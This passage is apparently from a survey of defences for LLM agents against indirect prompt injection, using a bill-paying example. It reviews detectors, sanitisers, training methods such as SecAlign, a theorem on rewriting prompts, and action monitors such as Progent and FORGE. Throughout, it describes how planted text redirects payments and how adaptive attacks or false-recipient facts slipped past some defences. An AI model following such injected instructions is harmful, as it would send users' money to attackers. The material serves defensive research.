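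It is less clear what the probes detect. In a case study of one model, *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) warned that a near-perfect score does not necessarily mean that a probe has found malicious content. Kale and Vishwanath then looked for shortcuts that probes could use in six text-based agents. In the usual training data, the harmless examples are other moments from the same attacked runs, so they come earlier or later in the conversation than the malicious ones and often follow shorter tool outputs. A classifier given only seven numbers about position and length reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98.

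They next compared each attacked moment with its "clean twin", the same moment in a run without the injection. In applications seen in training, standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins and 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. Adding examples of both kinds to the training data and slightly changing the classifier cut these rates to 17% and 11%. In new applications, the retrained probe still raised few false alarms, but at the default threshold it caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the standard probe.

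*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compares five ways of reading a model's internals, scoring them separately on attacks that succeeded and attacks that failed. The five include PIShield, a probe much like the one above, and Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention has moved away from the trusted instruction. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the two had almost identical overall AUCs, 0.793 and 0.794. But Attention Tracker scored 0.949 on successful attacks and 0.691 on failed ones, while PIShield scored 0.637 and 0.898. A bank would much prefer Attention Tracker's results, but the overall AUC hides this difference. Gupta and Tembey adapted both methods to a common format, so the results are for the adapted versions.

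### What a 1% false alarm rate means

Suppose a company's agents read a million tool results, one in 10,000 of which is malicious. The company's detector catches 95% of injections and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless results. It would flag 95 of the 100 malicious results and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 105 false alarms for each real one.

In general, if $r$ is the share of results that are malicious, $t$ the share of injections caught and $f$ the false positive rate, then

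$$\text{false alarms per real catch}=\frac{(1-r)\,f}{r\,t}$$

The same detector looks very different as $r$ changes:

| Share malicious | Real catches per million results | False alarms per million results | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 1.04 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 10.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 105 |

In the last row, the detector would need a false positive rate of about one in 10,500 to raise only one false alarm for each malicious result it catches. The share of malicious results varies by application. Kale and Vishwanath assume 1% in their cost estimates and note that this is close to an estimate for résumés but higher than estimates for web pages.

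The share of attacks in a benchmark is usually far from the share in any of these rows. In the test set of *From Detection to Decision* (2026), 88.2% of the texts were attacks, which inflates any measure that depends on that share.

The effect of a false alarm depends on how the software responds. If it halts the agent, the user loses the task, and each additional tool result makes this more likely. With ten harmless results per task and independent errors, a 1% false positive rate interrupts almost 10% of ordinary tasks. If a flag only sends the text to a slower second check, a false alarm causes a delay. At one second each, the 10,094 alarms in the example would take 2.8 hours to check. Kale and Vishwanath estimate that, at the default threshold, a standard probe would send 315,000 of every million tool outputs to the second check, compared with 74,000 for their improved probe. At the same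 speed, checking these would take 88 hours and 21 hours respectively.

If the two detectors made their mistakes independently, a second check with the same error rates would reduce the 9,999 false alarms to about 100 and the 95 correct detections to about 90. Their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, since an odd-looking bill would tend to trigger both.

### Mozilla.ai's test and its successors

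*Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (Mozilla.ai, 2025) tested ten open-source detectors on two sets of attacks from BIPIA, a benchmark that plants injections in ordinary documents. One set had 11,250 emails and the other had 22,550 tables. Both contained only attacks, so Mozilla.ai added the same 11,248 harmless prompts from another dataset, WildGuardMix, to each. It reported recall, the share of attacks flagged, and precision, the share of flagged texts that were attacks. The last column below is calculated from the email figures and the sizes of the sets.

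| Detector | Recall, emails | Precision, emails | Recall, tables | Precision, tables | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 26% |
| Deepset | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 56% |
| Sentinel | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 6% |
| Pangolin | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 32% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 25% |
| Harm Guard | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.96 | 1% |

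Mozilla.ai concluded that PIGuard was effective, and PIGuard was the only detector that did well on both sets by Mozilla.ai's measures. But if one text in 10,000 were malicious, a detector that flags a quarter of harmless texts would raise more than 2,600 false alarms for each attack it caught. The test design is also weak because every attack was inside an email or a table, while every harmless text was a typical chatbot prompt. A detector could therefore score well partly by distinguishing documents from prompts.

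The same test included two judge models, FlowJudge and GLIDER, which judged whether an agent's tool call was correct for the user's request. This tests detection of faulty calls, not injection, but a guardrail that checks actions needs the same ability. On 13,054 examples, FlowJudge detected 4% of the faulty calls and GLIDER 32%, so neither was usable. With three worked examples in its prompt, FlowJudge detected about half, but repeated runs on the same data agreed only modestly.

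Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, repeated the exercise in October 2026 with material that agents actually read. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for every AgentDojo task without any language model, which produced 339 tool outputs that are certain to be harmless, then replayed them with attacks in place. Liu did the same for τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents, and tested fifteen detectors on both and on BIPIA. The thresholds for catching attacks allowed 1% false alarms on each set:

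| Detector | Caught, BIPIA | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | AgentDojo tasks blocked at the default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 2.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 69.1% |

PIGuard, which won the Mozilla.ai test, was close to useless on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it flagged the message "Password updated." as an attack with near-total confidence. Liu found the likely reason in PIGuard's published training data, which includes 1,116 complete BIPIA examples. The data also contains most of the attack sentences that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts, and PIGuard caught those no more often than sentences absent from the data. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on text resembling tool outputs, led both agent benchmarks,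 and Liu found no such overlap in its case. Detection seems to depend on whether the training texts have the same form as the texts the detector will screen.

This also explains why the results in *From Detection to Decision* seem to contradict Meta's figures. At their default thresholds, both versions of Prompt Guard missed more than 90% of attacks in that paper's tests, and no method there caught more than 12.5% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate. Most of those attacks came from BIPIA, on which Liu also found Prompt Guard 2 weak. A detector's catch rate on one kind of text is therefore a poor guide to its catch rate on another. False alarm rates were more stable, and a detector that raised many false alarms on AgentDojo usually raised many on τ-bench too. A bank can easily measure false alarm rates by running a detector on its own agents' past tool outputs, most of which will be harmless.

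All of these attacks were static, so Liu treats the catch rates as upper bounds.

### Injecting the judge

A judge model is a language model that reads the attacker's text, so the attacker can try to inject the judge too. Mozilla.ai suggest this is probably why the dedicated injection detectors in their test were all classifiers, which output a label and cannot take on a new task. Classifiers are still vulnerable, though less so, because an attacker can get them to output the wrong label.

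Shi and colleagues reply that a model can be vulnerable as an agent and still reliable as a judge. Attacks succeeded 54.5% of the time when GPT-4.1 ran the agent without a defence, but GPT-4.1 missed only 0.13% of injected texts when it was used solely to detect them. This is plausible because the judge has one narrow question to answer, and the attacker's text must now get past the judge and still redirect the agent. The results answer the objection for attacks written to target only the agent, but not for attacks written to target both. Nasr and colleagues beat most of the defences they tried with adaptive attacks, which is a reason to doubt that the judge would remain reliable in that case.

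Guardrails can be useful without stopping every injection. A detector that catches 95% of injections leaves 5% for the next layer to handle, and Liu recommends using detectors this way, as a filter in front of system-level defences. Such a filter helps against people who spread the same few attacks across many websites, but it helps much less against someone who can keep trying. If each of 100 attempts had an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one did would be over 99%.

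The gain also depends on which attempts the filter removes. If it mostly catches crude injections that the agent would have ignored anyway, it reduces attempts far more than losses. PIShield's better scores on failed attacks suggest this pattern. Kale and Vishwanath found the opposite for their improved probe in new applications. For four of the six models, the agent fell for far fewer of the attacks the probe missed than of those it caught. Measuring the catch rate only on attacks that succeed without the guardrail would show which pattern a given detector follows.

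## Prompt sanitisation, text marking and model training

A developer who wants the agent to keep working when a bill looks suspicious can delete instructions from the bill or mark the bill as data before the agent reads it. A developer who controls the model can also train it to respond differently to the same text.

### Deleting instructions from tool results

In *CommandSans*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to delete every instruction addressed to an AI system, whether or not it looks malicious. Judging malice takes context, but a document such as a bill rarely has any reason to address an AI. The model leaves instructions to people in place, so a request that the customer pay by Friday should remain.

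1. GPT-4 marked the instructions to an AI in 4,000 harmless samples of tool use and ordinary instruction-following. When the team checked 100 samples from each run by hand, fewer than 5% on average had wrong labels.
2. The team used these samples to fine-tune XLM-RoBERTa-base, a model with 279 million parameters that labels each token as part of an instruction or not. Like other classifiers, it is harder to inject than a judge model.
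3. In use, the software deletes the labelled tokens and passes the rest of the tool result to the agent.

An extended version was also trained on 5,431 artificial tool results containing injections. The results below are from AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent.

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1% | 46.9% | 34.7% |
| Detector that blocks the agent | 7.2% | 7.8% | 0.0% |
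| Deletion of malicious text only | 79.4% | 54.0% | 21.9% |
| CommandSans | 74.2% | 63.0% | 5.8% |
| CommandSans, extended | 77.3% | 63.8% | 3.5% |

The third row comes from a comparable model trained to find malicious injections instead of instructions in general. It let through several times as many attacks, so the choice of what to delete seems to account for much of the gain. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the extended version reduced attack success to below 1%, but the agents completed four or five fewer of the 97 benign tasks.

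Results on other kinds of text were more mixed. On BIPIA, the first version cut attack success from 57.1% to 13.8%, but the extended version cut it only to 26.5%. Neither helped much with questions about code, because the sanitiser deleted the malicious instruction but left the malicious code beside it. On Zverev and colleagues' separation test, 82% of the cleaned texts matched the original harmless text exactly. The other 18% had lost text they should have kept or kept text they should have lost, and such errors matter more in an account number than in a summary.

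Das and colleagues also invited expert attackers to try the first version on an email agent. The attackers had the source code but not the trained weights, and they could see which words the sanitiser removed before they tried again. They succeeded in 2.8% of attempts, compared with 34.4% when there was no defence. Retraining closed one of the two gaps they found. The attack that used the other gap worked once in 360 attempts and contained no explicit instruction to an AI, so a method that looks for instructions has no obvious way to stop it. The extended version's lower figure of 1.7% is a static result, because the attackers had worked against the first version.

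*PARSE* (2026) raises the possibility that a tagger of this kind would delete harmless wording from legal and financial documents, which are full of terms like "shall" and "management directs". This remains a hypothesis because the five benchmarks that Das and colleagues used do not include such documents. A bank could test it on its own files with little effort.

### Rewriting and parsing by a larger model

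A general-purpose model can also do the cleaning. PromptArmor, which quotes the injected text and deletes it, made almost no errors with GPT-4o as the judge. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested PromptArmor with Gemini 2.5 Flash doing the cleaning. PromptArmor held attack success below 1% for three different agents, but benign utility fell by 12 to 16 percentage points and tasks took 1.8 to 2.4 times as long. The cleaner can also be attacked, as a judge model can. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) cites a system of model-based firewalls whose own developers used adaptive attacks to raise attack success against its sanitiser to 30% on Slack tasks.

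Parsing software keeps the data the agent needs and discards everything else, without having to recognise an attack. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, have the model specify, before each tool call, what data it expects, in what format, and within what limits. When the result arrives, the model extracts only the data that fits. From the bill, it would extract an account number and an amount, but not a planted command.

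Some tasks, such as summarising an email, need a whole passage. For these, Yu and colleagues first give the model the text and check whether it responds with a tool call. If it does, the model removes the words that prompted the call.

| Agent | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Benign utility, undefended | Benign utility, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% | 0.5% | 61.9% | 48.5% |
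| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.8% | 0.1% | 83.5% | 45.4% |

These attack rates are very low, but Qwen3-32B lost almost half its usefulness. Extraction alone kept benign utility much higher, at 63.9%, with average attack success at 0.8%. The second check lowered utility because the model often mistook normal data for a trigger and removed it.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not stop an attacker who supplies a false value in the right format, such as an altered account number. Every method that removes instructions has the same weakness.

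### Cleaning only when outside text drives the action

Most tool results are harmless, so cleaning all of them wastes time and risks damaging good data. CausalArmor waits until the agent proposes a consequential action, such as sending money, and then estimates which part of the context led to it. Let $Y$ be the proposed action, $|Y|$ its length in tokens, $C$ the whole context and $X$ one part of it. The influence of $X$ is

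$$\bar\Delta_X(Y)=\frac{\log P(Y\mid C)-\log P(Y\mid C\setminus X)}{|Y|}$$

which is large if the action becomes much less likely once $X$ is gone. The software computes this for the user's request $U$ and for each tool result $S$, and flags $S$ when $\bar\Delta_S>\bar\Delta_U-\tau$. At the default $\tau=0$, that means the tool result had more influence than the user. A second model then rewrites the flagged result, and the software blanks out the agent's reasoning from that point on and has the agent choose again. Without the blanking, average attack success rose from 0.3% to 1.8%, because the agent sometimes went on following a plan it had formed before the cleaning.

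Commercial models often do not provide the probabilities in the formula, so Kim and colleagues computed them on a small open model, Gemma 3 12B, and found this accurate enough.

They also give a bound on the risk. Suppose that, with the outside text removed, the agent prefers the user's action to any malicious one by at least $\beta$ in log-probability, and that the cleaned text adds a further margin $\gamma$. Over $T$ steps with $m$ possible malicious actions,

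$$P(\text{attack succeeds})\le T\,m\,e^{-(\beta+\gamma)}$$

With ten steps, five malicious actions and a combined margin of 10, the bound is 0.23%. With a margin of 3, it exceeds 100%, so it is uninformative. The derivation is sound, but it assumes that the cleaning works, which is what an attacker would try to prevent.

Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on AgentDojo with three agents. Attack success was at most 0.6% for each agent, and tasks took 1.2 to 1.3 times as long as without the defence. They also used DoomArena, a test in which a model writes each injection after reading the conversation so far. CausalArmor reduced attack success against Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%, while benign utility fell from 73.6% to 71.0%. However, the DoomArena attacker adapts to the conversation but not to CausalArmor.

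The bill example shows a likely weakness. Suppose the agent proposes a legitimate payment of 20 tokens with log-probability −2. The log-probability drops to −12 without the user's request and to −42 without the bill, which holds the account number. The request has an influence of 0.5 and the bill an influence of 2.0, so the software flags a legitimate bill. These numbers are invented, but in any task whose details come from a file, the file will tend to have more influence than the request. A false alarm here leads only to a rewrite, and the agent can still complete the task if the rewrite keeps the account number.

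Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) retested CausalArmor in *AgentSentry* and found that it intervened on 45% to 66% of benign tasks. Attacks succeeded 12% to 13% of the time on average, far above the original figures. The two teams used different agents and partly different attacks, but on the attack they shared, the success rate in the retest was still 4% to 13%. These results call for some caution because Zhang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own system.

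AgentSentry tests whether the agent would still propose the same action if only the controlling text were removed from the tool result. After each tool result, it reruns the agent's next step in up to four combinations, without letting any action take effect.

| | Tool result as received | Tool result after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | The action the agent proposes | Does the same action survive? |
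| Fixed probe in place of the request | Does the text try to steer the agent, and towards what? | Does that steering disappear? |

The probe makes the model quote any text meant to control it, and the software deletes the quoted spans. The software raises an alarm if both the proposed action and the steering disappear after this cleaning. It also checks for drift across three successive tool results and for an action that matches an earlier steering attempt. After an alarm, the agent continues from the cleaned text. A legitimate bill should pass, because an account number is not an attempt at control and the agent still proposes the payment after cleaning.

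Zhang and colleagues recorded no successful attacks in 949 cases for each of three agents, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.39%. Average utility under attack was 76.1%, and AgentSentry intervened on 2% to 5% of benign tasks. Much of that utility comes from letting the agent continue after an alarm. When AgentSentry stopped at each alarm instead, utility under attack in the workspace environment fell from 92.3% to 55.4%, with no gain in security. Even without an attack, AgentSentry made tasks take 2.2 times as long and use 2.5 times as many tokens.

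AgentSentry did fail in some harder tests. On long tasks where the injection acted late, came back through saved memory or built up from several sources, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded. Zhang and colleagues also aimed 36 attacks at AgentSentry's own mechanisms. Of these, 19 worked on the undefended agent, and two of those also succeeded against AgentSentry. Both presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact.

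### Adding a check on the destination

Lim and colleagues pair their sanitiser with a separate check of each action's destination, to catch false ones. The check accepts a recipient or account if the user named it, or if a read-only tool returned it in a field reserved for identities, such as an email's sender. An address that appears only in the body of a message fails, unless a fixed rule covers it. A local model can restore some refused calls, but the software never consults it when the target appeared in text the sanitiser removed.

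The sanitiser uses fixed rules and no model. With it in place, none of 2,847 attacks on three agents in AgentDojo's four environments redirected an action to the attacker, compared with an average of 30.5% without a defence. Benign utility averaged 52.2% with the sanitiser and 54.0% without a defence. One rule matches the template of the attack used in this test, so the result is weak evidence that the sanitiser would stop other attacks.

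The destination check provided most of the security. With a small Qwen3 model as the agent, it stopped every redirection on its own. Adding the sanitiser raised utility under attack by about ten points in two environments, because an agent that never reads the injection doesn't waste steps on it. The sanitiser also prevented one serious error, in which the local model approved a transfer to the attacker's account in AgentDojo's bill-paying task.

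Lim and colleagues then replayed attacks from three recent papers, and SPILLWAY stopped nearly all of them. None of those attacks had been adapted to SPILLWAY.

### Marking untrusted text

Text marking keeps all of the untrusted text and tells the model which words are data. In 2024, Microsoft researchers introduced a marking method called spotlighting, which has three forms. The simplest puts delimiters around the untrusted text and tells the model to ignore any commands between them. The second inserts a special character throughout the text so that every part is marked. The third encodes the text, which a capable model can decode but is less likely to obey. According to Das and colleagues, the original work reported that attack success fell from over 50% to under 2%.

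Later tests on agents have been much less encouraging.

| Test | Agent | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, marked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% | 23.3% |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2% | 13.2% |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 29.8% | 25.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 26.2% | 27.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.9% | 39.2% |
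| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-Max | 33.2% | 28.1% |
| Lim and colleagues | Average of three models | 30.5% | 28.3% |

The tests by Yu and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues used delimiters. Their figures show that delimiters alone are nearly useless against a standard attack, but they do not refute the claims for the other two forms. Wang and colleagues explain that the attacker's words still draw the model's attention away from the developer's. Repeating the user's request after the tool result adds about as little overhead and worked better in both tests, cutting attack success on gpt-oss-120b to 14.8%.

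Delimiters raised benign utility for two of the three agents that Yu and colleagues tested and lowered it slightly for the third. Adding them therefore does little harm, as long as developers don't then assume the agent is protected.

### Training the model to ignore commands in data

A mark works better if the model has learned what it means. Three methods from 2024 set the pattern for this kind of training.

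StruQ puts instructions and data in separate slots divided by reserved markers, and software strips any imitation of those markers from the data. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples in which the data contains a command and the correct answer ignores it.

SecAlign adds a wrong answer to each example. For an input $x$ with an injection in its data, let $y^+$ be a response to the user's instruction and $y^-$ a response to the injected one. Training adjusts the model $\pi$, starting from a fixed copy $\pi_0$, to reduce

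$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same function as in the linear probe, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the training responds to the difference. The loss falls as the model makes $y^+$ more likely and $y^-$ less likely, so the model learns which outputs to avoid as well as which to produce.

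OpenAI's instruction hierarchy extends the idea from two levels to several. The developer's system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks tool results. The model learns to follow a lower-ranked instruction only when it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. Das and colleagues cite a 63% improvement in protecting the system prompt, but this concerns direct injection and is little evidence of how well the model resists instructions hidden in documents such as bills.

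In 2025, Meta SecAlign applied the preference method to a full-sized model with published weights. Das and colleagues call it the first open-source language model with built-in injection defences. The same year, some of the same researchers published DefensiveTokens, a handful of artificial tokens that a developer places before the prompt. Training changes only those tokens, not the model, so a developer can omit them when the input is safe. Das and colleagues report a 0.24% success rate for handwritten attacks against DefensiveTokens. Adaptive attacks have since broken both spotlighting and Meta SecAlign.

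Tests of commercial models show the combined effect of everything their developers did in training. On AgentDojo's standard attack with no added defence, Kim and colleagues measured success rates of 32.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 5.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 2.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. They suspected that the training of newer models had included this attack, so they wrote two new ones. One of them succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 in 19.0% of cases, about eight times the rate of the standard attack. On DoomArena, attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 88.9% of cases, compared with 5.1% on AgentDojo. DoomArena's attacker is unusually powerful because it can delete the genuine data the agent needs, but the gap is too large to ignore. All three models date from 2025 and their successors may do better, though a low success rate for a published attack would be weak evidence of that.

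Unlike sanitisation, training the model deletes nothing from the bill and adds no extra model calls. But it requires access to the model's weights, and Yu and colleagues point out that developers must repeat it whenever the base model changes.

### A theorem about rewriting prompts

Every sanitiser described above either missed some attacks or reduced usefulness. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) proved that one class of sanitisers can never avoid this, and checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

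Let $X$ be the space of all prompts, and let $f(x)$ be a number measuring how badly the model behaves on prompt $x$. Choose a threshold $\tau$. A prompt is safe if $f(x)<\tau$ and unsafe if $f(x)>\tau$. A defence is a function $D$ that turns each prompt into another prompt before the model reads it. It may have three desirable properties:

- It is continuous, so similar prompts have similar rewrites.
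- It preserves utility, so $D(x)=x$ for every safe prompt.
- It is complete, so $f(D(x))<\tau$ for every prompt.

By the theorem, no defence has all three if $f$ is continuous, safe and unsafe prompts both exist, and $X$ is connected (all in one piece) and Hausdorff (any two different points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap).

1. Suppose $D$ is continuous and preserves utility. If a series of prompts approaches a limit and $D$ leaves each of them unchanged, continuity means that $D$ leaves the limit unchanged too.
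2. $D$ leaves all safe prompts unchanged, so it also leaves unchanged every prompt that safe prompts approach.
3. The safe prompts cannot include all of their own limits. If they did, $X$ would fall into two separate pieces, the safe prompts and the rest. So safe prompts approach some prompt $z$ that is not itself safe.
4. Since $z$ is a limit of safe prompts, $f(z)\le\tau$. Since $z$ is not safe, $f(z)\ge\tau$. Hence $f(z)=\tau$.
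5. By step 2, $D(z)=z$, so $f(D(z))=\tau$. The defence has failed to bring $z$ below the threshold, so it is not complete.

Suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, the risk of each is its value, so $f(x)=x$, and the threshold is 0.5. A defence that preserves utility must leave prompts below the threshold unchanged, including 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999. If it is also continuous, it must leave 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 is not below the threshold.

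Giving up continuity, utility preservation or completeness removes the difficulty. Sending every prompt from 0.5 upwards to 0 and leaving the rest unchanged makes every prompt safe but is discontinuous at 0.5. Sending every prompt to 0 is continuous and complete but useless. An incomplete defence can fail on as few as one prompt. Let $D(x)=x$ up to 0.5 and $D(x)=1-x$ above it. This defence is continuous and preserves utility. It turns 0.51 into 0.49 and 0.9 into 0.1, and fails only at 0.5.

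The basic theorem therefore guarantees one failure exactly at the threshold, where the model's behaviour may be harmless. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge this and prove two stronger results. The first is that prompts close to $z$ must stay close to the threshold after rewriting, though possibly on the safe side, as 0.49 is. The second is that a whole region stays clearly unsafe, but only if risk rises steeply enough compared with how fast the defence can reduce it. Risk does not rise steeply enough in the one-dimensional example.

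They tested the region result on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using a map of 82 kinds of prompt. To meet the theorem's conditions, they built a defence that moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction in which risk falls. The theorem predicted that three kinds would stay unsafe, and those three did, along with 65 others. No engineer would build such a defence. A simpler one, which moved prompts further towards safety in jumps, left none unsafe on the same map. The map covers users asking for harmful content, not instructions hidden in tool results.

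The theorem's continuity condition fits real text poorly. Prompts are strings of separate tokens, with nothing halfway between a bill that contains a command and one that does not. CommandSans either deletes a token or keeps it, so its output changes in jumps. Bhatt and colleagues reply that a continuous risk function $f$ can always be drawn through any finite set of measurements. That is true, but the theorem also needs a continuous $D$, and the prompt $z$ may fall between real texts, in which case no attacker could write it.

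Their version for finite sets does not assume continuity. If a defence leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe prompt safe, it must send two different prompts to the same result. An unsafe prompt $u$ becomes a safe prompt $D(u)$, and $D(u)$ stays as it is, so both end up as $D(u)$. A sanitiser is meant to do this, since a poisoned bill should come out identical to the clean one. Any record of the attack therefore has to come from the text before cleaning.

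The theorem also does not cover training, changes to the model's architecture, guardrails that block prompts, output checks or human approval. It supports only the conclusion that smooth rewriting alone cannot be perfect, and gives no reason to expect the other defences to fail.

The theorem favours the defence by assuming that each prompt has a definite risk, which the defence can use. If an account number has been altered, the risk depends on whom the user owes money, and rewriting the text cannot supply that fact.

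## Reference monitors and privileges that change during a task

A reference monitor leaves the text of the bill alone. It assumes that the model may already be obeying an attacker, and it checks each action the model proposes before the action takes effect. James Anderson described the idea in a 1972 report for the US Air Force, with three requirements that Narisetty and colleagues apply to agents:

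- The monitor is always invoked. If the agent has a second route to the bank, the rules on the first one are worthless.
- The monitor is tamper-proof. An agent that can edit files must not be able to edit the file that holds its own rules.
- The monitor is small enough to verify. Someone must be able to establish that it does what it should, which nobody can do for a language model.

The rules usually follow the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Under this principle, a program should have only the permissions its job requires. An agent's job changes with every request, so a person or a system has to keep deciding which permissions it needs.

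### One tool call under Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that sits between an agent and its tools. Its policy is a list of rules, each of which names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on the arguments. For an agent paying the December electricity bill, a suitable rule would allow send_money only if the recipient is the electricity company's account and the amount is at most 150. This rule would not allow a payment to anyone else, even if text in the bill had persuaded the agent to make one.

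1. The agent proposes a call to send_money, with the attacker's account as the recipient and 98.70 as the amount.
2. Progent selects the rules for send_money and puts any that forbid calls ahead of those that allow them.
3. It substitutes the proposed arguments into each rule's conditions. The first rule whose conditions all hold decides the matter. Here the recipient is wrong, so no rule applies.
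4. Progent blocks every call that no rule allows.
5. A fallback then takes over. Progent can end the run, ask the user, or return an error message. By default it returns a message that gives the reason and repeats the user's request, so the agent can still go on to pay the right account.

This check doesn't use a language model, so an attacker cannot override it with injected instructions. How much protection it gives depends on the rule. The table applies three versions of the rule to four invented calls.

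| Proposed payment | Rule on the tool | Rule on tool and payee | Rule on tool, payee and amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.70 to the electricity company | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 98.70 to the attacker | Allow | Block | Block |
| 9,870 to the electricity company | Allow | Allow | Block |
| 98.70 to the electricity company again | Allow | Allow | Allow |

A rule on the tool alone is useless here because the task and the attack need the same tool. The rule must also specify the payee, and it is hard to decide where that information should come from. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, discuss CaMeL's fixed rule for send_money, which requires the recipient to come from the user. This rule blocks a user's request to pay the bill in a particular email, because the account number is in the email. It also doesn't restrict where the amount comes from. If the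 user asks the agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet and the agent looks up the price online, an attacker can inflate the payment by planting a false price.

Progent also comes in a proxy version that users can add without changing the agent's code. The proxy fails Anderson's first requirement if the agent has built-in tools, because calls to those tools never pass through it. Developers who embed Progent in the agent can check those calls too.

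### Rules about earlier events

The repeated payment in the last row passes because the conditions refer only to the call in question. FORGE, the monitor that Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) present in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, can take the history into account. It records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event it may have influenced. Users write the rules in Datalog, a database query language in which every question has a definite answer that the computer reaches in finite time. One of the published examples is

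`Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).`

This rule blocks an action `a` if `a` is a protected call and the record contains no approval. A bank could write a rule of the same form to block a second payment of the same bill.

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that FORGE enforces its policy provided that it intercepts every relevant action and receives accurate facts. They do not guarantee that the policy itself is safe, so FORGE will allow an unsafe payment if the rules permit it.

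FORGE reduced usefulness on AgentDojo but increased it on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. On AgentDojo, the rules were based on the data's origin. Attack success fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, but benign utility also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. On τ²-bench, the rules came from an airline's and a retailer's written policies. The share of tasks completed rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer. The airline's rules were specific enough to catch the model's own mistakes, such as cancelling a booking that did not qualify, and the error message gave the model a chance to correct itself. The check added a median of less than a millisecond.

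A model can translate written policies into Datalog, but Palumbo and colleagues stress that the translation is not guaranteed to be correct. It may omit or add conditions, so someone has to check it against the original policy before use.

### Policies written before the agent reads anything

One set of rules for every task will be too loose for some and too tight for others. An assistant needs send_money to pay a bill but not to summarise last month's spending. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, a Google prototype in which a language model writes a new policy for each request. The model receives the request, the tool documentation and any context the developer has marked as trusted, such as the user's name and address book. It never receives the contents of emails or files, so an injection there cannot influence the policy. Ordinary code then enforces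 the policy.

In one example, Alice asks the agent to go through her unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The policy allows send_email only if the sender is Alice, the recipient has a work address and the subject contains "urgent". It forbids delete_email. Each rule comes with a reason in plain English that a person can review. Reviewing the code matters too, because the published pattern for recipients accepts any address that contains the work domain, even if the address doesn't end with it.

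Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 computer tasks, five times each. They also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities to an employee.

| Policy | Average tasks completed, of 20 | Blocked inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, no changes of any kind | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

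With Conseca, the agent completed almost as many tasks as it did with the loose fixed policy. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had told the agent to carry out the instructions in urgent emails. The test is small, and a single planted email provides little evidence of how well Conseca would stop determined attackers.

The isolation that protects Conseca's policy writer also keeps it from reading a bill, so it cannot write a policy that names the account number on that bill. It can restrict payments to a list of trusted payees, if the developer supplies one, or leave the payee open.

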